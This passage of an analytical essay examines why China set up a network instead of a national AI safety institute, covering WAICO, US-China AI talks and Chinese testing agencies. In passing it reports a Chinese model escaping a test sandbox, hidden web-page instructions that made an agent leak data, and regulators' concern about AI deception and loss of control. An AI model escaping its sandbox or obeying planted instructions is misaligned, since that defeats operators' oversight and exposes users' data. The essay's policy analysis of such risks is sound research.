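Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation body in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi repeated the proposal at the APEC summit that October. For a year, no country publicly announced that it would join, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. AI Central infers that a good deal of private diplomacy preceded the signing.

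The foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China. The other founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, with ten countries from Africa and twelve from Asia (The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China's legislature was the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

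WAICO is an independent organisation, not a UN body, though its members agreed to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke at the Shanghai conference the next day and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). His presence gave WAICO some of the legitimacy that Beijing seeks from the UN, while China kept the advantages of a founder and host.

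This evidence supports the leadership claim. It is much less clear that WAICO took the place of an institute, because it does different work. Its mandate covers cooperation on governance, technical assistance, research, policy dialogue and support for developing countries (ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*). That list does not include testing advanced models. Xi's pledges at the conference had the same emphasis. He promised 5,000 training and research places for people from developing countries over five years and a weather-prediction system for thirty countries.

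AI Central also reports on an academic study from June 2026 that compared WAICO with fifteen other AI governance bodies. None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put development at the centre of its agenda, so China had found a need that the network was not trying to meet.

At WAICO's first summit, held in Beijing in November 2026, the Iranian delegation proposed a department for AI ethics, condemned the military use of AI, and asked for affordable access to computing power and models, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The article is mostly about access and ethics, but it comes from an Iranian newspaper and focuses on Iran's part in the meeting, so other delegations may have raised the risks of advanced AI.

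### Kenya and the two-bloc reading

The membership of the two bodies appears at first to divide into two blocs. No G7 country or EU member joined WAICO, as The Business Times noted in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The United States created its own project, Pax Silica, in late 2025 to protect AI and chip supply chains. According to CISS, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, some people in American policy circles saw WAICO as China's response to it.

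Kenya does not fit the rivalry explanation. It was a founding member of the network in 2024 and is one of WAICO's ten original African members, making it the only country confirmed to belong to both. Of the network's other nine members, six are G7 countries or the EU, and the regional breakdown of WAICO's founders has no place for Australia. South Korea and Singapore are not among the Asian founders named in news reports, but those reports name only some of the twelve.

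Brazil and Indonesia, like Kenya and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit in 2023 and later helped found the Chinese organisation WAICO.

Kenya belongs to both groups, which shows that neither demanded that a member choose sides, though one shared member is too little to disprove a division between the major powers. Kenya can discuss testing methods in one group and seek training and technology in the other. The two-bloc reading therefore fits the United States and China, and perhaps Europe, better than most WAICO members, which never had the option of joining the network.

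China has also invited countries from the other side. Its ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join WAICO in November 2026, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China reportedly made the same offer to the European Commission, which had already signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU. The Brussels outlet Rapporteur reported this offer from unnamed sources, and the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az relayed it in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Such invitations are easy to make, and Beijing may not have expected anyone to accept. Still, China was offering rivals a seat in a body it had designed, as the leadership claim predicts.

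Western governments are not united either. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers, even though Britain coordinates the network.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Rivalry does not rule out cooperation on AI safety, since the Chinese and US governments started to discuss it again in 2026. According to AI Safety in China, they had not formally discussed AI risks for two years, although Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

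| Date | Step | Who acted for China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva | Foreign policy officials |
| May 2026 | Xi and Trump agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue | Xi; the foreign ministry announced it |
| September 2026 | First session, during trade talks in the United States | The trade delegation; the commerce ministry announced it |
| Late September 2026 | Xi and Trump agree in Washington to further talks and a channel for AI incidents | Xi |
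| November 2026 | Xi and Trump pledge more cooperation on AI in Shenzhen | Xi |

The September session took place during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That put AI alongside tariffs and investment. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led on AI for his side and had a more specific agenda. He wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors and to agree protocols for threats such as autonomous AI agents that nobody can control.

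It is still unclear who speaks for China on AI below the president. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan expected either the National Development and Reform Commission or the foreign ministry's arms control department, which coordinates AI affairs within the ministry, to take the lead. He added that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, had reportedly helped set up the talks with Bessent, although the finance ministry has little to do with AI policy. The senior foreign ministry official for AI is Sun Xiaobo, who addressed a UN meeting on AI in August.

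None of these accounts describes a role for the association, although its founders built it to represent China in discussions of AI safety. Its absence doesn't mean it has failed, because it was meant to talk to institutes and the dialogue is between governments. If the commission does take the lead, the association may have a supporter in the talks, since a commission official confirmed that it had government support.

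Unofficial contact continued throughout. Fu's centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) urged the governments to support joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing as well. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Before that, the governments had discussed risks but had not promised to compare how they test for them.

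Such exchanges depend partly on having agencies that can take part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' agreement will produce "a channel rather than a process". The same warning applies to the United States, whose testing body is weaker than it was.

Competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Three days later Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Both leaders called the meeting constructive but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces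 Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

### Tests of Chinese models abroad

The British and American institutes test Chinese models. In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which found that they trailed American models in performance and were much easier to misuse or hijack. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI, so the technical evaluation also became part of the competition between the two countries.

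The British institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in August 2026. The Straits Times reported that the model got around the sandbox, the closed computing environment in which it was running. American models have escaped controls in similar ways, so the finding matters beyond China. The new channel between Washington and Beijing might cover incidents of this kind, although a British institute found this one.

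No Chinese body appears to have taken part in either evaluation, and none needed to. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models without asking the developer. The Shanghai AI Laboratory likewise tested foreign models without any known involvement by the British or American institutes. Each side can therefore study many of the other's models without sharing anything. But published weights allow this only after a model's release, so the pre-release testing that Bessent wants to discuss would depend on the developers' cooperation.

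### Whether WAICO replaced the association

In September 2025, when WAICO was only a proposal, Geopolitechs wrote that it was "set to replace" the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It argued that the Cyberspace Administration would keep control of domestic regulation and let the new organisation represent China and its allies abroad. It also compared WAICO's future role to that of the British, French and American institutes.

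Part of this has come true. China's leaders have backed WAICO with a speech by the president, the foreign minister's signature and a place in the country's law, but have given the association almost no public support. The association's main event shrank from a public plenary in 2025 to a closed-door dialogue in 2026.

But the association did not disappear, and at that dialogue the organisers still described it as representing China in talks with safety institutions. WAICO could hardly take over that role, because an organisation of 38 states cannot speak for one of them in a meeting of national institutes, and its published mandate includes nothing like the evaluations those institutes carry out. The prediction was right about where political attention would go but wrong about the comparison with foreign institutes.

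### What rivalry can explain

The evidence contradicts the claim of refusal. China was excluded from the network, though the motives for this can only be inferred. The leadership claim best explains China's own choices, but it needs correcting, because China has also accepted talks with the United States that it does not lead, and its scholars ask for reciprocity in them. China seems to want a part in writing the rules, and it leads where it can get others to follow.

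That partly explains the association's form. Scientists wanted to join a network that had not invited China, and the leadership had more ambitious diplomatic plans of its own, so a loose body that could talk to foreigners suited both.

Rivalry is a weaker explanation for why the government did not create a testing institute for its own use. Exclusion from a foreign network would not have stopped the government from testing models at home, and WAICO did not remove the need for testing. If anything, competition with the United States increased that need. China's leaders could have had a national institute alongside WAICO and the dialogue with Washington, as the United States has a testing body alongside Pax Silica and the same dialogue.

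## Domestic institutions as an explanation

If neither the summits nor rivalry explains why the Chinese government did not have its own testing institute, the reason may lie in the institutions it already had. This domestic-fit explanation has three versions. Existing agencies and laboratories may already have been doing an institute's work. They may each have wanted the national role, in which case a network spared the government from choosing one of them. Or a body devoted only to safety may have fit poorly with the official position that development and *anquan* deserve equal weight.

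There is plenty of evidence about the existing work, some about the competition and little about the awkwardness. No Chinese official has publicly explained the decision, so the only way to judge these claims is to compare them with what the agencies did.

### Who was already doing the work

The best survey of the Chinese system before the Paris launch is *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which Elmgren and Guest wrote in October 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They reviewed a fixed list of English-language writing on Chinese AI governance. They also searched Google and Sogou in Chinese for two possible names for an AI safety institute, and for "AI safety" combined with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They then repeated the Chinese searches on government websites only.

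An organisation qualified if it worked on research and evaluation, on standards or on cooperation, and if it belonged to the government or had close links to it. If this work was only a small part of what an organisation did, Elmgren and Guest looked for more than one sign of it, such as several publications. They left out most university and company researchers, and agencies that only fund research.

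They recommended five organisations and credited three of them (CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI) with some work in all three areas. Some of that credit is generous, since they knew of no international cooperation on safety organised by the Shanghai laboratory. The table below omits their fifth choice, Xue Lan's policy institute at Tsinghua, and adds the CAC and the Beijing city institute, which they described but did not recommend.

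| Body | Who stands behind it | Its part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Central government | Reviews generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public |
| CAICT | MIIT | Has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State funding | Builds safety tests and leads a working group on evaluation |
| BAAI | Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology | Runs FlagEval, a platform for testing large models |
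| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing city government | Researches safety; released a tool for auditing an AI agent in 2026 |
| TC260 | National standards administration, with guidance from the CAC | Writes standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |

Of these bodies, only the CAC can keep a product off the market. Elmgren and Guest thought that if China ever blocked a model over safety, the CAC would probably make the decision. The British and American institutes never had that power, so copying them would not have given Beijing any new authority.

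By March 2024, CAICT had already evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies took part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps sell a product.

The closest equivalent to an institute may have been a working group on safety evaluations led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It sat under an industry association that the CAC manages, and its sixteen members included the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT), Tsinghua University, Tencent and a law firm. The members met regularly, worked on technical standards and shared evaluation methods, activities that Elmgren and Guest compared to those of an AI safety institute.

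This division of labour helps explain which part of the model China adopted. China had testers, a standards committee and a regulator, but no obvious partner for foreign institutes. Elmgren and Guest considered the CAC an undesirable partner because of its central role in censorship. In August 2025, their think tank added a note to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* pointing out that the survey had already described most of the association's members.

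Some well-placed people still thought the existing bodies were not enough. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for an institute in July 2024, and two city governments founded new safety bodies that summer. They would have had little reason to act if CAICT and the other bodies had seemed to cover everything.

### New risks, old agencies

How the government has handled AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, gives better evidence for domestic fit. An agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* traces the official response:

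- On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions.
- In mid-March, CNCERT warned that web pages could carry hidden instructions that made the agent leak data.
- A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a guide for users, jokingly titled the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual".
- TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing the software safely.
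- The industry alliance that CAICT helps to run tested the security of cloud providers that host it.

CAICT also worked with two universities to disclose a vulnerability and a patch, and the Beijing institute released its audit tool. Concordia AI does not say that any agency is in charge, and nobody seems to have proposed a new one.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents. They require developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour, and to recover from it, and say users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. The phrase covers an agent that misbehaves while working, and does not necessarily mean a system that permanently escapes human control. Officials are also drafting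 a national standard on agent security.

TC260 has treated the wider subject in the same way, by revising one document every September.

| Edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework | Who helped to draft it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Contributors from across the AI field | Sorted risks into those in the technology, those in its use, and indirect effects on society |
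| 2.0, 15 September 2025 | CNCERT, with research institutes and companies | Risk grading, and more than 30 safety measures in total across the stages of a system's life |
| 3.0, 14 September 2026 | The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, among others | Risks from agents and from AI in physical machines |

The stated purpose of TC260's 2024 framework was to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which reproduces the committee's English text. That first edition already covered loss of control, and TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 the committee added that such an AI's intelligence might increase suddenly, and adopted a principle of "preventing loss of control".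 SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) notes that the committee kept the original structure and added detail to each part. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) similarly describes the third edition as an update to the list of risks and the measures against them.

None of the three editions is binding, but they matter because of who backs them. The Carnegie Endowment thought the second edition could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said regulators might use the third as a benchmark when overseeing AI products. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC, having issued its rules on generative AI, has chosen to keep its influence through these yearly updates rather than rush out new binding rules.

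Legislators took the same approach when they added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the revision as part of a wider strategy of putting AI provisions into existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. The revision created no new duties for developers. In autumn 2025, TC260 also published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents, work that another government might have given to its AI safety institute.

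So officials have repeatedly responded to new concerns about AI by giving more work to existing agencies. This pattern fits the absence of an institute well, but most of these examples date from after the Paris launch. They are better evidence for why the government has not created an institute since then than for why it did not create one in 2024.

### A network without a winner

Several bodies could have claimed to be the national institute. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI each ran an evaluation platform (Fangsheng, OpenCompass and FlagEval, respectively), and they answered to different patrons. The new city bodies in Beijing and Shanghai also looked like candidates.

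Naming any one of the existing bodies as the national institute would have raised one ministry or city above the others. The association did not require that choice. Its founders brought in CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI on equal terms, left out both city bodies and, as far as is known, appointed no director.

When a later body needed leaders, the same institutions shared the posts. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. Previously, one group had handled AI alongside quantum computing and other new technologies. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, which is linked to the CAC; CAICT, which is linked to MIIT; a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security; and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

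WG9 is partial evidence against the idea that the government cannot choose between the rival laboratories, because TC260 picked the head of one of them to chair the group. But chairing a standards group matters less than running a national institute with its own staff and budget, so the other laboratories had less to lose by agreeing.

Bodies within the same ministry also compete. CAICT, which belongs to MIIT, released a broader version of its safety benchmark in February 2026. In July another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies to build a second benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the centre justified the project by saying that current frameworks could not meet the needs of safety governance. That justification is hard to reconcile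 with the idea that existing bodies were already doing the work well. The ministry may see the two benchmarks as serving different users, since the centre wants a standard platform to help industry comply with rules, but it now has two bodies building tests for the same kind of model.

The rivals also work together a good deal. CAICT developed Fangsheng with BAAI and two other partners, and set up a joint centre for large models with the Shanghai laboratory. This makes it less likely that hostility between them blocked an institute. Still, they may have been content to collaborate only as long as none of them had to work under another.

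Scattered authority did not prevent the United States from creating an institute. Asia Society describes an American system in which no agency clearly owns the evaluation of advanced models, and cyber, intelligence, energy and commerce officials each hold part of the responsibility. The Commerce Department nonetheless set up an institute inside its existing standards agency. MIIT could have done something similar by giving CAICT a new title. That would have taken little effort, and the claim that the work was already assigned cannot explain why it did not happen. Resistance from the CAC, the science ministry or the cities would explain it, but nobody has published evidence of such resistance, and the rumours of friction between agencies come from private conversations.

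### Development and anquan

Chinese leaders rarely mention the dangers of AI without mentioning its benefits. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a greater global consensus on balancing development and safety, Concordia AI reported. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing put equal emphasis on the two and would hold to "the bottom line of security" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). An official who proposed a body for safety alone might therefore seem to be favoring safety over development.

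The association's founders avoided that problem by putting development first in its Chinese name. Beyond the name, the evidence for this mechanism is weak. Giving safety and development equal weight could just as easily justify a safety institute, because China already has many organisations that promote AI development and an institute would help to balance them.

Officials have also repeatedly created bodies devoted to *anquan*. In 2024 the Beijing and Shanghai city governments set up organisations with "AI safety" but not "development" in their names. TC260 focused WG9 on AI safety too, and both TC260 and CNCERT specialise in cybersecurity. No one seems to have objected that these bodies neglected growth.

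The balance therefore probably shaped the association's name and the tone of its documents more than it affected whether China would have an institute. Similarly, when the Trump administration wanted less talk of safety, it replaced "safety" in the American institute's name with "standards and innovation" but kept the institute's testers.

### What the tests were looking for

Britain conceived of an AI safety institute partly as a way to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operators' control. Chinese testers in 2024 mostly looked for other things, which seriously weakens the claim that they already filled the role of an institute.

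CAICT published its first safety results in April 2024. It put 7,343 questions to eight language models, seven of them Chinese and one, Llama 2, American. The questions fell into twelve categories:

- violent and pornographic content
- ethnic, religious and gender bias
- public order and morality
- psychological pressure
- personal information, corporate secrets and intellectual property
- dangerous chemicals
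- "anti-human tendencies"

Only the last two touch on catastrophic risk, and only lightly. A question that draws out hostile remarks about humans measures what a model writes, not whether it could deceive an operator or copy itself to another computer.

The safety scores also give little indication of what a determined user could extract from a model. Each model received a responsibility score, the share of questions it answered accurately and appropriately, and a safety score, which also counted refusals as successes. A model that refused every question would have had a perfect safety score. Counting refusals this way is sensible if the aim is to keep bad answers away from the public. CAICT published the scores without saying which model had earned which.

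BAAI's FlagEval platform checked for content that is "harmful to the national image" or "maliciously slanders the CCP". It also tested whether models would help with cyberattacks and other crimes, which British officials would recognise as safety testing, but not whether models could cause harm on their own. TC260's February 2024 standard set out tests for bias, privacy, copyright and political control, but none for the long-term risks its drafters mentioned.

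The Shanghai AI Laboratory was an exception. In January 2024 its researchers published a study of whether models would explain how to synthesise harmful compounds or write hacking tools. But the laboratory had no known power to make companies submit their models, so this was research on dangerous abilities rather than official supervision.

By 2024, Chinese agencies had covered ordinary harms and political content, but not most catastrophic risks. Their work could have made an institute unnecessary only if the government did not consider those risks urgent, which may have been the case. In a November 2025 report, CAICT accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

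The explanation then becomes that the government had testers for the risks it cared about most and saw no pressing need to test for the rest, rather than that existing bodies did the institute's work. The think tank's ranking came a year after the key decisions, so it cannot prove what ministers thought in 2024. But it came from one of the main testing bodies, and it fits what that body chose to measure.

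### Whether the testing has changed

A defender of the original claim can reply that Chinese testers have since moved towards testing for catastrophic risks. The best example is the set of evaluations the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. Before then, according to AI Frontiers, China had engaged little with risks such as strategic deception by AI or the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

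CAICT has also moved, but more slowly. In July 2025 it published coding safety assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. The scores in the published report are mostly anonymous. Concordia AI reports that most of the coding models CAICT evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. These tests resemble the early work of the British institute, which also began with cyberattacks.

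Much of CAICT's other work in 2025 still concerned content. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before answering, and found sensitive material in 6% of cases. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. It also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. Concordia AI judged that CAICT's published results were narrower in 2025 than in 2024, covering only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models.

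The clearest sign of change is CAICT's revised benchmark of February 2026, which added a category for frontier safety, covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as categories for particular industries and for agents. But the first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

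The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. Ding noted, among others, tests of the safety of AI smartphones, the trustworthiness of development platforms and how much code AI writes without human help. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run the full set of frontier tests and publish the results. A company that wanted a certificate could have its model assessed in June or July, but nothing in the announcement suggests that assessment was mandatory.

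The other MIIT benchmark, which the industrial security centre announced in July 2026, has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None of these headings refers to weapons or loss of control, and Chen mentions false answers, leaked data and attempts to trick models into ignoring their safeguards. However, the centre plans to cover 31 specific risks, and some of them may be severe.

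WG9's plans are similarly mixed. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results. Four days later, TC260 listed priorities for the year that included agents, guardrails, data protection and AI services that imitate people, but had no item on biological weapons or on models that resist control. The agents item may cover some of these risks, and Concordia AI expected a fuller plan to follow.

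Xi Jinping has given the subject more weight than any of these agencies has. According to MIRI, he called in July 2026 for constantly improving "measures to forestall loss of control", along with technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But Graylin and colleagues returned from Shanghai that month with the impression that regulators still concentrated on information security and politically sensitive content rather than catastrophic misuse.

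The reply therefore holds for official documents, one laboratory and some tests of cyber misuse, but not yet for the routine testing of Chinese models. Asia Society concluded in 2026 that Beijing still lacked "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test advanced models have no power over them, while officials with power do not know how to test them. An institute on the British model would not have closed that gap completely, since it too would have had expertise without authority.

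The timing also weakens the reply, because an agency that began to consider deception in 2026 cannot be the reason the government saw no need for an institute in 2024. The recent changes can show how the government responds as its concern grows. So far it has widened CAICT's benchmark, created a working group inside TC260 and issued guidelines through the CAC, as the domestic-fit explanation would lead us to expect.

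### Whether "fit" can explain anything

A sceptic could say that this explanation would have fit whatever China had done. If the government had founded an institute in 2024, someone could have argued that it suited a strong central state, that CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory could supply the staff, and that the Third Plenum had called for oversight. An explanation that fits both outcomes does not show why either one happened, unless its supporters say beforehand what would prove them wrong.

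Each mechanism does rule something out. The claim about existing work would be in trouble if:

- government records showed that officials had judged the existing tests sufficient and wanted an institute anyway, but dropped it for diplomatic reasons
- the government now created a national testing institute while leaving the duties of CAICT, TC260 and the CAC untouched

The claim about competition would be wrong if ministers had agreed on a lead body well before February 2025 and still chose a network. It would also be weaker if a single agency took over safety testing and the government still did not create an institute, since there would then be no rivals left to protect. If the claim about development and *anquan* is right, officials will avoid national bodies devoted to safety alone. The creation of WG9 is already evidence against this, although a working group is much less prominent than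 an institute.

One forecast also counts against the sceptic's charge. Three months before the launch in Paris, Elmgren and Guest suggested that a Chinese institute might be a consortium of existing bodies. They had just finished mapping those bodies, so they got the form right from what they knew of domestic institutions, before there was any outcome to fit. But they did not predict that the government would stay in the background, and no one is known to have forecast that the consortium would have no staff or testing role of its own.

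## How much one country's case can show

The summits, the rivalry with the United States and the agencies China already had each account for part of what happened, but the evidence for this all comes from one country. A single case can refute a strong claim but can rarely show which of several other causes was at work.

### What a contrary case refutes

China's case disproves the claim that taking part in the AI summits is sufficient for a country to create an AI safety institute. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but its government has created no institute. MandE NEWS's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, a page on evaluation methods, notes that a single contrary case can disprove a claim of this kind. Other signatories without institutes also disprove it, but many of them, unlike China, have no company building advanced models.

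Few researchers would defend so strict a claim, and a weaker one can still be true despite the exception. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon makes this point about a dispute over the causes of revolutions. Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats help to bring revolutions about, and Barbara Geddes criticised the argument with evidence from other countries. Sekhon finds the criticism valid if Skocpol meant that threats always lead to revolution, but he finds that Geddes's own data support Skocpol if she meant only that threats make revolution more likely. Testing the weaker claim requires comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the supposed cause.

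Comparing the Bletchley signatories with other countries suggests that the summits helped spread the model. By February 2025, at least nine of the 29 signatories (about 31%) had an institute or an official equivalent, compared with at most one of the more than 150 countries that had not signed. A Chinese government institute would have raised the signatories' share only to about 34%, so its absence barely affects the comparison. The gap may still exaggerate the summits' influence, since the hosts chose whom to invite.

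China's case also cannot show which other condition mattered, because China differs from the early adopters in several ways at once. Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) calculates a researcher's degrees of freedom as the number of cases minus the number of possible causes, minus one. One country and three possible causes give minus three, which is too few to support a causal claim.

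Fearon sees only two ways to test a causal claim about a single case. The researcher can add real cases, or can imagine the same case without the supposed cause and argue about what would have happened. Many case study specialists prefer to look for more evidence inside the one case. Fearon doubts that this avoids the problem of having only one case, because he thinks statistical principles still apply when cases are few.

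### Hoops and smoking guns

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs the sequence of events within a case and checks whether the supposed cause led to the outcome. Stephen Van Evera set out four tests for the evidence, according to TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for people who evaluate education programmes. Andrew Bennett later did much to develop the method.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
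|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | Still possible, but not proven | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | Strongly supported | Weakened, but still possible |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with its rivals ruled out | Eliminated |

A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way. A doubly decisive test requires evidence that meets both conditions, which is rare in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Nothing published about the Chinese case comes close.

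The summit explanation fails a hoop test if it means that attendance pushed governments into creating institutes. In that case, the Chinese government should have had one to announce by the Paris summit, fifteen months after Bletchley. It had none, and its delegation left the association to the founders.

A more modest version remains possible, in which the summit only gave the founders a date to work towards. But TASO, citing Bennett and his co-author Jeffrey Checkel, advises that the more a researcher modifies a hypothesis, the more important it is to test the new version on fresh evidence. Otherwise the hypothesis becomes a "just so" story that explains away one anomaly after another. If the modest version is right, the association should also have been busy at the next summit, in New Delhi. No source reports an association event there, although that summit clashed with the Chinese New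 Year.

A record of Chinese officials shelving a planned institute because the network had shut China out would strongly support the geopolitical explanation. No such record is public, but how much that matters depends on how likely an outsider would be to find one. Bennett and Checkel use the example of feeling for change in a pocket, where finding nothing is good evidence that there is none. Outsiders cannot search Chinese ministries' files that thoroughly, so the missing record weakens the explanation only a little.

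The domestic-fit explanation also has to pass a hoop test. For the government to have decided that it needed no institute, Chinese agencies must already have been working on AI *anquan*. The explanation passes, since CAICT had been evaluating AI systems since 2018, but this is weak support because some adopters would pass too. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* describes how the European Union and Singapore turned existing bodies into their institutes. A harder test would be whether Chinese officials in 2024 thought the existing evaluations were good enough, which nobody outside the government knows.

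### A worked example with invented numbers

A researcher can express these tests as probabilities by giving each explanation a starting probability, multiplying it by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The numbers below are illustrative guesses.

Each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one third. The evidence is that China had no counterpart to the AI safety institutes for fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, and that a Chinese network then launched at the Paris summit.

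| Explanation | Chance of no counterpart for 15 months | Chance of a network launched in Paris | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Geopolitical | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Domestic fit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The long wait before the Paris launch is strong evidence against the summit explanation, because pressure on governments should have worked faster, although the launch itself supports it. Domestic fit is the best-supported explanation overall because it accounts tolerably well for both the wait and the launch, even though another explanation predicts the launch better.

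Domestic fit's lead is only as reliable as the guessed probabilities. Someone who thinks a Paris launch was almost certain under the summit explanation might raise 0.7 to 0.9, which would change the results to about 0.32 for the summits, 0.26 for geopolitics and 0.42 for domestic fit. The summits would then rank above geopolitics, but domestic fit would still lead, even if the 0.7 were raised to 1.

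The 0.2 matters more. If it rises above about 0.34, the summit explanation becomes the most probable. Real cases offer no clear guide to the right number. Of the eleven parties to the Seoul leaders' statement, at most three, or 27%, had no institute by the Paris summit. Of all 29 Bletchley signatories, about two thirds had none. Using two thirds would put the probability of the summit explanation just over one half. But if most attendees created no institute, China's inaction is what one would expect, and the summits explain very little.

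The calculation also wrongly assumes that exactly one of the explanations is true. The summit could have set the association's launch date while the existing agencies determined its form, and exclusion from the network could have given the founders their argument for creating it. A result of 0.45 for domestic fit therefore does not mean that domestic institutions account for 45% of the outcome.

Adding a combined explanation changes the result considerably. Suppose that domestic institutions caused the delay, with the same 0.6, and that the summit attracted the launch, with the same 0.7. The product is 0.42, well above the figure for any other explanation. If all four explanations start with a probability of one quarter, the combination ends at about 0.44 and domestic fit alone falls to 0.25. The combination does well partly because it uses the best-fitting number for each piece of evidence,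 so its supporters would need separate evidence for both halves. None of the four explanations covers the possibility that China's leaders thought catastrophic risk was remote.

### If China had been invited in 2024

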